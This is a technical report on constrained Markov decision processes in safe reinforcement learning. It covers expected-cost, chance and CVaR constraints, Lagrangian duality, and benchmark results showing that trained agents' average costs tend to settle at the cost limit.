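# Expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

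## Constrained Markov decision processes and the distribution of cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to collect reward and must keep one or more separately measured costs within limits. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave the model its standard form, motivated by control problems with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, later adopted the model to specify safety requirements. For example, a robot should reach its goal quickly while avoiding areas where it could do damage.

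### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a reward r(s, a). The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run under that policy, from a random starting state to the final step. Solving the MDP means finding a policy that maximizes the expected total reward.

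A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) for each step and a cost limit d, which the designer chooses. Write C for the episode cost, the sum of c over all the steps of one episode. The standard problem is then:

maximize E[total reward] over policies π, subject to E[C] ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Many papers also discount, multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so that early steps count for more. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard for describing which policies a constraint allows. In Safety Gym, their suite of simulated robot tasks, the benchmark uses indicator costs, which are 1 for a step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise, so C is the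 number of unsafe steps in an episode.

### One distribution, three summaries

The episode cost is a random variable. The starting state varies, the environment responds to the same action in different ways, and the policy itself may choose at random, so a thousand episodes under one unchanging policy can produce a thousand different values of C. Choosing a policy means choosing a whole distribution of costs. A constraint has to pick some feature of that distribution and hold it to a limit, and this report follows three such constraints:

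- The expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d, limits the average cost over episodes.
- The chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ ε, limits the share of episodes that go over d.
- The CVaR constraint, CVaR(C) ≤ d, limits the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes.

CVaR stands for conditional value-at-risk. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that episodes exceed with probability at most ε, so it marks roughly where the worst fraction ε of episodes begins. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents learning algorithms for the chance and CVaR versions. It defines CVaR with a confidence level α, where α = 0.95 corresponds to ε = 0.05 here.

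In this invented example, most of the policy's episodes have a low cost and a few have a very high cost, with d = 25 and ε = 5%. The table lists the possible costs in order and marks where each summary falls among them.

| Episode cost | Share of episodes | What lies at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | |
| 10 | 25% | Average cost, E[C] |
| 20 | 10% | Value-at-risk |
| 25 | none | Cost limit d, with 5% of episodes above it |
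| 50 | 4% | |
| 110 | none | CVaR, the average of the worst 5% |
| 350 | 1% | |

The policy meets the expected-cost constraint with 15 units to spare and the chance constraint exactly, but it misses the CVaR constraint by a wide margin. If the rarest episodes cost 700 instead of 350, the average cost would rise only to 13.5 and CVaR would rise to 180, while the probability of a violation would stay at 5%.

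*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, including limits on every single step and limits that must hold with probability one. Some formulations imply others. With an indicator cost, every episode that contains an unsafe step adds at least 1 to the count, so keeping the average count per episode to at most 0.05 also keeps the probability of an unsafe episode to at most 5%. The reverse does not follow, because a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in 4% of episodes and none in the rest meets the 5% limit but has an average count of 4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats cumulative and probabilistic constraints as related but not equivalent.

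### Letting the policy see the cost so far

The policy defined above depends only on the current state. This is enough for an expected-cost constraint, as long as the policy may randomize. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why, crediting the result to Altman. A policy's expected reward and expected cost depend only on how often, on average, it takes each action in each state. For any policy, even one that uses the full history, a memoryless policy can match these frequencies by choosing each action in each state in the same proportion as the original policy does. The memoryless policy then has the same expected reward and expected cost.

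It need not have the same distribution of C. Chance and CVaR constraints depend on whether the costly steps are spread evenly over all episodes or clustered in a few, which average frequencies do not determine.

*SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives an example with two states, ten steps and a cost limit of 5, in which each step in one of the states adds 1 to the cost. The best plan is to spend five steps in the costly state and then leave. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same on the fifth costly step as on the first. An agent that instead tosses a fair coin to decide where to spend each step has an average cost of exactly 5, so it satisfies the expected-cost constraint. But it exceeds the limit in 386 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of tosses, or about 38% of episodes.

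In an example this simple, tracking the time or alternating between the two states would also work. When costs occur at random, neither is reliable, and the policy needs the total cost so far. State augmentation lets the policy observe this total along with the original state. The agent then has more situations to learn about, and by Mhamed and Gu's count, their two states become twenty.

An equivalent method is to track how much of the limit remains. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use a budget z that starts at d and becomes (z − c)/γ after each step. Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps the update rule the same at every step; without discounting, the rule is plain subtraction. The next value of z depends only on the current z, state and action, so adding z to the state makes the problem Markov again, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can be applied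 to it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) similarly argues that, with a budget of damage events, a policy needs only the current state and the remaining budget. For CVaR, Chow and colleagues cite a result by Bäuerle and Ott that an optimal policy needs only the time step, the state and the accumulated discounted cost.

Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most MDP algorithms rest, holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, while limits on each individual path do not have this drawback. The likely reason is that an average lets the agent exceed the limit in some possible futures if it stays far enough below it in others, so behavior that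 suits the whole plan can look wrong within a single future.

### Why keep cost apart from reward

Ray and colleagues argue against the simpler alternative of subtracting the cost from the reward with some weight w and solving an ordinary MDP for r − w·c. Their main objection is that the designer can't work out the right weight in advance, because no formula converts a cost limit d into w. Too small a weight produces an unsafe agent, and too large a weight may produce one that learns nothing. They also point out that a fixed weight doesn't guarantee safe behavior during training, even if the final policy is safe.

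Later experiments support the complaint about weights. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best weight varied greatly from task to task. Even after this search, the weight they selected for a cost limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75 on a circling task, far below the limit, and 28.05 on a box-pushing task, above it. The usual alternative is to adjust the weight automatically during training, and the weight is then called a Lagrange multiplier.

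In some problems no weight is right, even in principle. The 2020 blog post describes a world with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 unit of reward but loses 1 unit on a second scale, whose average must not fall below zero. Staying on the left earns nothing on either scale, and starting on the right earns 1 on both. If the agent starts on the left in 80% of episodes, the best feasible policy stays there in three out of four of those episodes. If the two scales are combined using a weight, moving is always better than staying, always worse, or exactly as good, depending on the weight. When the two are equally good, the three-in-four mixture is one of infinitely many tied solutions, so maximizing the combined reward does not single it out.

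Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to deep learning in general, where the trade-off between objective and constraint can be shaped so that no weight makes the right solution optimal, even tied with others. They also argue that constraints improve accountability, because raising a limit from 25 to 50 visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a weight can relax it just as much and look like routine tuning. For soft preferences, they accept that a weighted sum may be the better choice.

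Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit d marks that point. A weighted sum has no such limit and credits every unit of cost reduction at the same rate, however low the cost already is. The argument suits a requirement such as a motor's torque limit, but it suits an indicator cost for injuries much less well, because the only natural saturation point there is zero, and any d above zero is an amount of harm that somebody has decided to accept.

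A more fundamental objection is that constraints do not solve the problem of specifying what the agent should do. Much unsafe behavior in reinforcement learning comes from reward functions that look correct but are not. A CMDP still needs a reward function, and it adds a cost function that can be wrong in the same way, for example by omitting a hazard the designer did not think of.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with the main line of work on that problem, which tries to learn objectives from human data rather than have people write them by hand. Techniques that learn a reward function from people's judgments can also learn a cost function. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating cost from reward makes this learning easier, because a learned cost should carry over from task to task. A reward for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling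 another, but a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building.

This only partly answers the objection. A learned cost can also be wrong, and an agent that respects a limit on the wrong cost can still do whatever that cost omits. The claim about transfer is plausible, but the Safety Gym experiments do not test it, since all the benchmark costs are hand-written indicators. The stronger argument for separating the cost from the reward is practical. When the cost has its own function and limit, an evaluator can measure C directly, check it against d, and look for omissions in the cost function without first disentangling it from the reward.

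## Limits on average cost

Most algorithms for CMDPs limit an average. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) lists three standard methods (constrained policy optimization, Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS) that enforce their limits differently but all constrain an expectation. The average itself comes in two common versions:

- Finite horizon: E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ d, for episodes of H steps.
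- Discounted: E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, summed over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

The finite-horizon version suits tasks of fixed length. For tasks with no natural end, discounting keeps the total cost finite. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. An agent that incurs its costs late can meet a discounted limit of d and still exceed d in undiscounted cost, because discounting gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 100 counts for only about 0.37.

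A limit on average cost allows individual episodes to exceed the limit. Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode, choosing between a safe action with reward 1 and cost 0 and a risky action with reward 2 and cost 100. The cost limit d is 25. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 1 + p and its average cost is 100p, so p can be at most 0.25. The best feasible policy therefore takes the risky action in 25% of episodes, for an average reward of 1.25 and an average cost of 25, even though each of those episodes costs four times the limit.

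### Occupancy measures and the linear program

In longer tasks an action also affects which states come later, so average cost is no longer linear in the policy's probabilities. It is linear in visit frequencies, as Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) set out for the finite-horizon case in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*. The occupancy measure q_h(s, a) is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. The average cost is the sum of q_h(s, a)·c(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, and the average reward is the same sum with r in place of c, so both are linear in q.

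Some tables of numbers q do not correspond to any policy. A valid table has no negative entries, and at the first step its entries for each state add up to the probability of starting there. At every later step, the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving in it:

Σₐ q_h(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′)·q_{h−1}(s′, a′), where the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a′.

Any table q that meets these conditions comes from a policy, which takes action a in state s at step h with probability q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b). Finding the best feasible policy is therefore a linear program, which maximizes a linear function of q subject to linear conditions, including the cost limit.

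*Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) gives the discounted version, which uses a single table q(s, a) for all steps. Each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to that state-action pair, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the entries add up to 1. The cost limit must also be multiplied by 1 − γ, so for γ = 0.99 a limit of 25 on the discounted cost becomes 0.25.

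The linear program also shows why the best policy may have to randomize. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. Without a cost limit, the corners correspond to deterministic policies, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit cuts through the region and creates new corners between the old ones. In the two-action task, the region is the line from p = 0 to p = 1, and the limit cuts it at p = 0.25. The only feasible deterministic policy is to play safe every time, for a reward of 1.

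However, very little randomization is necessary. Jiang and Ye show that some optimal table has no more non-zero entries than the number of states plus the number of binding constraints. Each state the agent visits has at least one non-zero entry, so a robot with ten thousand states and one cost limit needs to randomize in at most one of them. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) similarly shows that, for total undiscounted cost with J constraints, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies is enough.

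The timing of the randomization does not affect the average cost, but it matters to anyone exposed to that cost. For limits on long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that it can be optimal for the agent to choose a deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it forever. In the two-action task, this could mean a fleet of four robots in which one always takes the risky action and the other three never do. The fleet's average cost is 25, as required, but the robot taking the risky action has a long-run average cost of 100.

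The linear program needs the transition probabilities and has at least one unknown for every state-action pair. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it as efficient for moderate numbers of states and actions but not directly applicable to large problems. Backward induction, the usual way to solve a finite-horizon MDP, can't replace it because, as Kalagarla and colleagues point out, the Bellman equations behind it fail under the constraint. Methods for large problems usually penalize cost in the objective instead.

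### The Lagrangian and the price of cost

Write R for the total reward in an episode. The Lagrangian charges a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and pays the same price for each unit below it:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

For a fixed λ ≥ 0, maximizing L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, since the term λd is the same for every policy. Call the maximum g(λ). A feasible policy has E[C] ≤ d, so its L is at least E[R]. Therefore g(λ) is an upper bound on P\*, the best reward of any feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, D\*. The difference D\* − P\* is the duality gap. The dual problem has one unknown per constraint, regardless of the number of states, and it is convex because g is the maximum of functions that are each linear in λ.

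In the two-action task, L = 1 + 25λ + p(1 − 100λ), and the solution changes abruptly with the price:

| λ | Best share of risky episodes | Average cost | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 100 | 1.625 |
| 0.01 | any share | anywhere from 0 to 100 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0 | 1.5 |

The lowest bound, 1.25, equals the reward of the best feasible policy, so there is no duality gap. The optimal multiplier is 0.01 because the risky action adds one unit of reward and 100 units of cost. The multiplier is also the gain in average reward per unit increase in the limit d. Raising d from 25 to 26 allows the risky action in 26% of episodes and raises the average reward by 0.01.

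When there is no gap, the optimal price and the optimal policy obey a rule called complementary slackness. Let π\* be the best feasible policy, with reward R\* and cost C\*, and let λ\* be the optimal multiplier. Then

P\* = E[R\*] ≤ E[R\*] − λ\*(E[C\*] − d) ≤ g(λ\*) = P\*.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities, and the first gives λ\*(E[C\*] − d) = 0. Therefore, either the average cost is exactly d or λ\* is zero. If d were 150 in the two-action task, the agent could take the risky action every time at an average cost of 100, so the limit would not restrict it and λ\* would be zero.

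Spoor and colleagues describe a constraint's shadow price as the slope of the curve of best achievable reward against allowed cost. With their best fixed weight for each limit, raising the cost limit d from 10 to 25 increased the return from 5.80 to 23.80 on a goal-reaching task, but only from 43.42 to 45.16 on a circling task. They also found that the slope can vary within a single task, so tightening the limit can reduce reward very little at one level and sharply at another.

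### Zero duality gap

The two-action task has no duality gap, but this does not obviously hold in general, because the constrained problem is not convex in the policy's probabilities. Suppose the agent chooses between actions A and B twice and incurs a cost of 1 if the two choices differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B both have an average cost of 0, but tossing a fair coin for each choice has an average cost of 0.5. Under a limit of 0.25, the two fixed policies are feasible, but the policy halfway between them is not.

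Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is nevertheless zero for the discounted problem, under these conditions:

- The reward and cost of a single step are bounded.
- At least one policy has an average cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).
- The policy may assign any probability distribution over actions to each state.

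The proof uses occupancy measures. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, some policy has the averaged measure, and its reward and cost are the averages of those two policies' rewards and costs. The curve of best reward against allowed cost therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This rules out the shape that Ramirez and colleagues warn about in deep learning, where the right trade-off lies in a dip that no weight can reach. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already proved that there is no gap for certain problems with countably many states.

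Slater's condition keeps the multiplier λ\* finite. If a policy earns an average reward of R₀ and its average cost is below the limit by s, then g(λ\*) is at least R₀ + λ\*s, so λ\* is at most (P\* − R₀)/s. In the two-action task, always playing safe gives a bound of (1.25 − 1)/25 = 0.01, which in this case is exactly λ\*. Jiang and Ye satisfy the condition by assuming that every state has a "null action" that uses no resources. The condition fails when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, because no policy can then have an average cost below the limit. The theorem by Paternain and colleagues does not apply in that case, but by linear programming theory a finite problem still has no duality gap as long as some policy is feasible.

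The result also depends on the constraint being an average. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a problem with one decision state and two actions in which limiting the peak cost leaves a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another counterexample, in which an average must stay within its limit under every transition rule in a set.

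### From the right price to a feasible policy

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that, because the duality gap is zero, constrained learning is fundamentally no harder than ordinary learning, apart from finding the multipliers, which is relatively simple. But several policies can maximize the Lagrangian at the right multiplier, as in the two-state world described earlier. In the two-action task at λ = 0.01, even the policy that always takes the risky action maximizes it, with an average cost of 100.

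*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways around this. Many proofs for algorithms that adjust the policy and the multiplier together concern a mixture, formed by storing every policy produced during training and picking one at random for use. The constraint then holds on average over the random pick, but the policy in use may be well over the limit, like the one robot in the fleet of four. Training can also drift between such policies. A section below covers the oscillation of the multiplier.

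The other way is to add a small bonus, with weight τ, for the policy's entropy (its randomness). Each value of the multiplier λ then has a unique best policy. In the two-action task, the bonus makes the odds of the risky action equal to exp((1 − 100λ)/τ). With τ = 0.1, the policy takes the risky action in 25% of episodes when λ is about 0.0111. Because the bonus slightly changes the problem, the result is generally only close to the original optimum.

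### What changes for neural networks

A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, so the zero-gap theorem does not cover it directly. Paternain and colleagues prove an approximate version. Suppose that for any policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ν in total, in every state. The value of the network's dual problem is then at most P\* and falls short of it by no more than

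(B₀ + λ′B)·ν/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are bounds on the reward and cost of one step, and λ′ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With both bounds and λ′ equal to 1, γ = 0.99 and ν = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 2, on a scale where the largest possible total reward is 100. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) still relies on this bound.

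They tested the effect in a grid world with two bridges, where the agent was allowed to use the unsafe shortcut with probability at most 1%. The gap effectively vanished when they solved the problem exactly for each multiplier. It grew when they forced the agent to treat groups of neighboring positions as one, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful route.

The assumption about ν is demanding. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network, however large, can't put 25% of its probability on one action and 75% on a very different one, which is the kind of mixture a binding constraint may require. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual proof needs a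 policy class that covers all Markovian policies. It instead assumes that a saddle point exists, meaning a policy and a multiplier that are each optimal given the other, but this is hard to check for a particular network. The theory is a good reason to try Lagrangian methods with neural networks, but it does not guarantee that the resulting policy meets the constraint, so the policy's average cost still needs to be measured.

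### When an average is the right limit

A limit on average cost suits harms that add up across episodes, where low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the example of wear and tear on a robot's components. If the cost in the two-action task is wear in dollars, the operator pays the total and has little reason to care which episodes caused it. Over a thousand independent episodes, the expected bill is about $25,000, with a standard deviation of about $1,370.

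The same arithmetic can mislead when each total belongs to a different person or machine. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, discuss budgets such as maintenance crew-hours and lifetime dose limits. A maintenance company may be able to offset one job that takes many crew-hours with several that take few, but a low dose for one patient does not help another who has received too much. In Kim and Jang's experiments, several strategies kept the average cost within the budget while more than a fifth of the cost distribution lay above it.

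Later low-cost episodes cannot offset irreversible harm, because if the risky action destroys the robot, those episodes never take place. Montenegro and colleagues also warn that expected cost may not be a reliable measure of safe behavior in safety-critical settings.

A limit on average cost can control irreversible harm, up to a point, if the designer gives that harm a high enough cost. If a death costs 1,000,000 and d is 25, the constraint keeps the expected number of deaths to at most 25 per million episodes. But if the same cost function also counts scratches, the agent can offset a higher risk of death by causing fewer scratches. Giving the irreversible event its own indicator cost and its own limit prevents this trade. If the event can happen only once per episode, its average cost is then its probability. For costs that vary in size, a limit on the average also allows rare violations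 far above d, and a later section shows how large they can be.

### Easy starts can pay for hard ones

The expectation E[C] also averages over starting conditions. Suppose that in the two-action task 80% of episodes have an easy start, where the risky action earns 1 extra unit of reward as before, and 20% have a hard start, where it earns 3. The risky action costs 100 in both. The best feasible policy always takes the risky action after a hard start, which uses 20 of the 25 units of average cost allowed. It uses the other 5 units by taking the risky action in 6.25% of episodes with an easy start. Anyone who bears the cost of hard starts therefore faces an average cost of 100, but the policy is still feasible because the average cost of easy starts is low.

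This happens because all starting conditions share one Lagrange multiplier, so the agent incurs cost wherever doing so gains the most reward per unit of cost. If the hard starting conditions are hard because people are nearby, no separate limit on cost protects those people. Averaging cost over the prompts given to a language model causes the same problem.

The optimal policy also depends on the mix of starts. If hard starts rise to 30%, the same policy has an average cost of about 34 and is no longer feasible. The new optimum takes the risky action in about 83% of hard starts and never in easy ones, so the best action after an easy start depends on how common hard starts are. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) notes more generally that a constrained problem may have no policy that is optimal for all starting conditions, because the best actions in different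 states depend on one another.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) instead applies the limit to each starting state separately, excluding those from which no policy could meet it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favors state-wise constraints, as a more rigorous definition of safety than one global limit. In the example with 20% hard starts, a separate limit of 25 for each start would allow the risky action in a quarter of episodes from any start, hard or not. The average extra reward per episode from risky actions would fall from 0.65 to 0.35. Each limit would still apply to average cost, so a quarter of the episodes from every start would still cost 100.

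## Why trained agents settle at the cost limit

By complementary slackness, the best feasible policy has an average cost exactly equal to the limit d whenever raising d would allow a higher reward. In most safety benchmarks an agent can earn more reward by behaving less safely, so in theory a well-trained agent's average cost will equal d.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in finite problems with discounted totals, every best feasible policy has an average cost of exactly d, the limit, if every policy that maximizes reward without regard to cost exceeds it. The proof takes a feasible policy whose average cost is below d and mixes in a small share of a reward maximizer. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture earns more reward and still meets the limit if the share is small enough.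 The original policy therefore wasn't the best. In the two-action task, a policy that takes the risky action in 20% of episodes has an average cost of 20 and an average reward of 1.20. If the agent takes the risky action in one-sixteenth of episodes and follows the original policy in the rest, the average cost rises to 25 and the average reward to 1.25.

The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. A neural network can stop improving at a policy whose cost is still below the limit. Fan and colleagues show that a small change to the network can increase reward by using some of the remaining cost allowance, if the changes that raise cost also tend to raise reward. This condition need not hold everywhere.

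Lagrangian training also pulls the cost toward d through the way it updates the multiplier. The usual gradient update raises the multiplier in proportion to how far the measured average cost exceeds d, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under d. Whether the policy is good or bad, the multiplier stops moving only when the average cost equals d or the multiplier has reached zero.

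### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues published the first broad set of results in 2019, using Safety Gym. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots, three jobs and two densities of obstacles. The robots are a point that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The jobs are reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. The layout changes at random every episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with any unsafe contact costs 1, so the limit of d = 25 allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps.

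The experiments compared five algorithms, each trained with three seeds (independent training runs) per task. Two are PPO and TRPO, standard algorithms that ignore cost, and two are their Lagrangian versions. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty at every update from a local approximation of the problem. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with PPO's result on each task set to 1.

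| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Violation is the amount by which the final average cost exceeds 25, or zero if the cost is lower. Cost rate is the cost per step over all of training. The Lagrangian agents removed about 98% of PPO's excess cost, but their return was two-thirds to three-quarters lower than PPO's. Much of that loss came from tasks they never learned. PPO learned to walk with Doggo, while PPO-Lagrangian got no return and TRPO-Lagrangian got about 5% of PPO's.

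Ray and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods enforce constraints more or less reliably and that CPO fails to, probably because of approximation errors. They do not claim that costs settle at 25, and this can't be determined from their violation score, because final costs of 0 and 24 both score zero.

Their learning curves plot the average cost against a dashed line at the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later reported final costs as numbers in a comparison of implementations that included OpenAI's original code. On four navigation tasks with a limit of 25, that code's TRPO-Lagrangian agents finished with average costs of 19.5, 23, 23.5 and 26. Its PPO-Lagrangian agents finished lower, between 13 and 24, and its CPO agents had costs of about 50 to 91.

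Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, adds more robots and tasks, including some in which a walking robot must move as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. Agents trained with its own algorithm library end up near the cost limit much less consistently. Ji and colleagues report final costs for 26 single-agent tasks. PPO-Lagrangian was within 20% of the cost limit on only six of them, and TRPO-Lagrangian on seven. Across tasks, costs ranged from zero to more than two and a half times the limit.

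On 11 of the 26 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian finished below half the limit. On six of those it also earned at most 13% of PPO's return, so the low cost is probably because the agent had learned to do very little. The other five are real exceptions to the prediction. However, Ji and colleagues used few seeds and evaluation runs, and a Lagrangian agent's cost can swing widely during training, so the final policy's cost may reflect a temporary swing.

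### Moving the limit

A better test is to change the limit and see whether the cost changes with it. Spoor and colleagues did this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in a study from October 2025, revised in March 2026. Besides training agents with the 25 fixed multipliers described earlier, they chose two cost limits for each task. For each limit, they trained agents with the best fixed multiplier, with the gradient update, and with a PID update, which uses a formula from industrial controllers. With ten seeds for every setting, this came to 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

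The table gives Spoor and colleagues' average costs over the last 5% of training for the two automatic updates.

| Task | Lower limit | Gradient | PID | Higher limit | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 9.61 | 4.10 | 25 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 10 | 9.06 | 27.47 | 25 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 10 | 7.78 | 15.56 | 25 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 10 | 8.88 | 10.68 | 25 | 25.35 | 20.36 |
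| Hopper speed | 25 | 24.54 | 26.56 | 400 | 357.75 | 347.49 |
| Walker speed | 25 | 22.64 | 29.82 | 400 | 381.70 | 417.78 |
| HalfCheetah speed | 25 | 22.26 | 16.76 | 400 | 315.36 | 386.97 |
| Ant speed | 25 | 27.75 | 18.60 | 400 | 323.48 | 376.74 |

With the gradient update, all 16 averages lie between 78% and 111% of the limit, and four are above it. On the goal task, the cost was 9.06 under a limit of 10 and 25.52 under a limit of 25. The PID update was less consistent, with seven averages above the limit. Its worst result was on the goal task, where the cost was 27.47 under a limit of 10 and hardly changed when the limit rose to 25. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, so these results are weak evidence about PID control in general. That setting used step sizes of 0.0001, compared with 0.035 for the gradient update, so the multiplier may have risen too slowly.

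The fixed multipliers serve as a control because training does not adjust them to bring costs toward the limit. The circling agents mentioned earlier had a fixed multiplier, and their cost stayed at 4.75 under a limit of 25. On the four speed tasks with the same limit, fixed-multiplier agents had average costs between 0.52 and 6.31. With a limit of 400, their costs ranged from 284 to 506. Costs followed the limit most closely when the gradient update kept adjusting the multiplier.

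Judging by the returns, this adjustment seems to matter more than the theorem. When the limit for the hopper rose from 25 to 400, the gradient-updated agents' average cost rose from 24.54 to 357.75, but their average return stayed at about 1,683. For the ant, the cost rose from 27.75 to 323.48 and the return fell from 3,387 to 2,727, although results varied greatly between seeds. Costs may have risen without improving returns because the multiplier falls whenever the cost is below the limit. This weakens the penalty, so the agent does less to avoid costs and its average cost rises toward the new limit.

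Other experiments also show that agents can reach the cost limit without doing the task well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applies a limit of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its PPO-Lagrangian agents, trained with the true cost function, finished with average costs between 18.50 and 20.78 on all six. On the pushing and button tasks they earned almost no reward, with returns of 1.81 and 2.62, but still had costs of 19.82 and 18.50. On those two tasks, costs probably started above the limit and fell to it. A clumsy robot hits things even when this earns it no reward, and the penalty stops growing once the average cost is down to the limit.

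*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used a faster simulator to test many training settings with a cost limit of 25. Cost stayed close to the limit in most settings of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS, but reward depended strongly on ordinary settings unrelated to safety. On a pushing task, limiting PPO to smaller policy changes per update raised the reward of three constrained methods from 25–34 to about 81. An average cost near the limit is therefore poor evidence that an agent has found the best feasible policy.

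Some agents finish above the limit, and others settle well inside it. In *OmniPiano* (2026), simulated robot hands play the piano under a limit on actuator power. Agents trained with CPO and CUP were still above the strictest of four limits after five million steps. On a goal-reaching task, Fan and colleagues found that two methods without a learned multiplier, CRPO and ESPO, settled well inside the limit.

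### The slope of the return-cost frontier

In Spoor and colleagues' study, each fixed multiplier gives one point on a graph of return against cost. These points trace the return-cost frontier, whose slope is the shadow price described earlier. A limit is therefore most restrictive where the frontier is steepest.

Spoor and colleagues describe three shapes of frontier. On the circling task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. On the button task, its slope is roughly constant. For the hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

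The hopper's measured curve becomes steeper as the cost rises, which the true frontier cannot do because it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The steepening therefore probably comes from policies that PPO failed to improve, or from the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied, rather than from the task itself.

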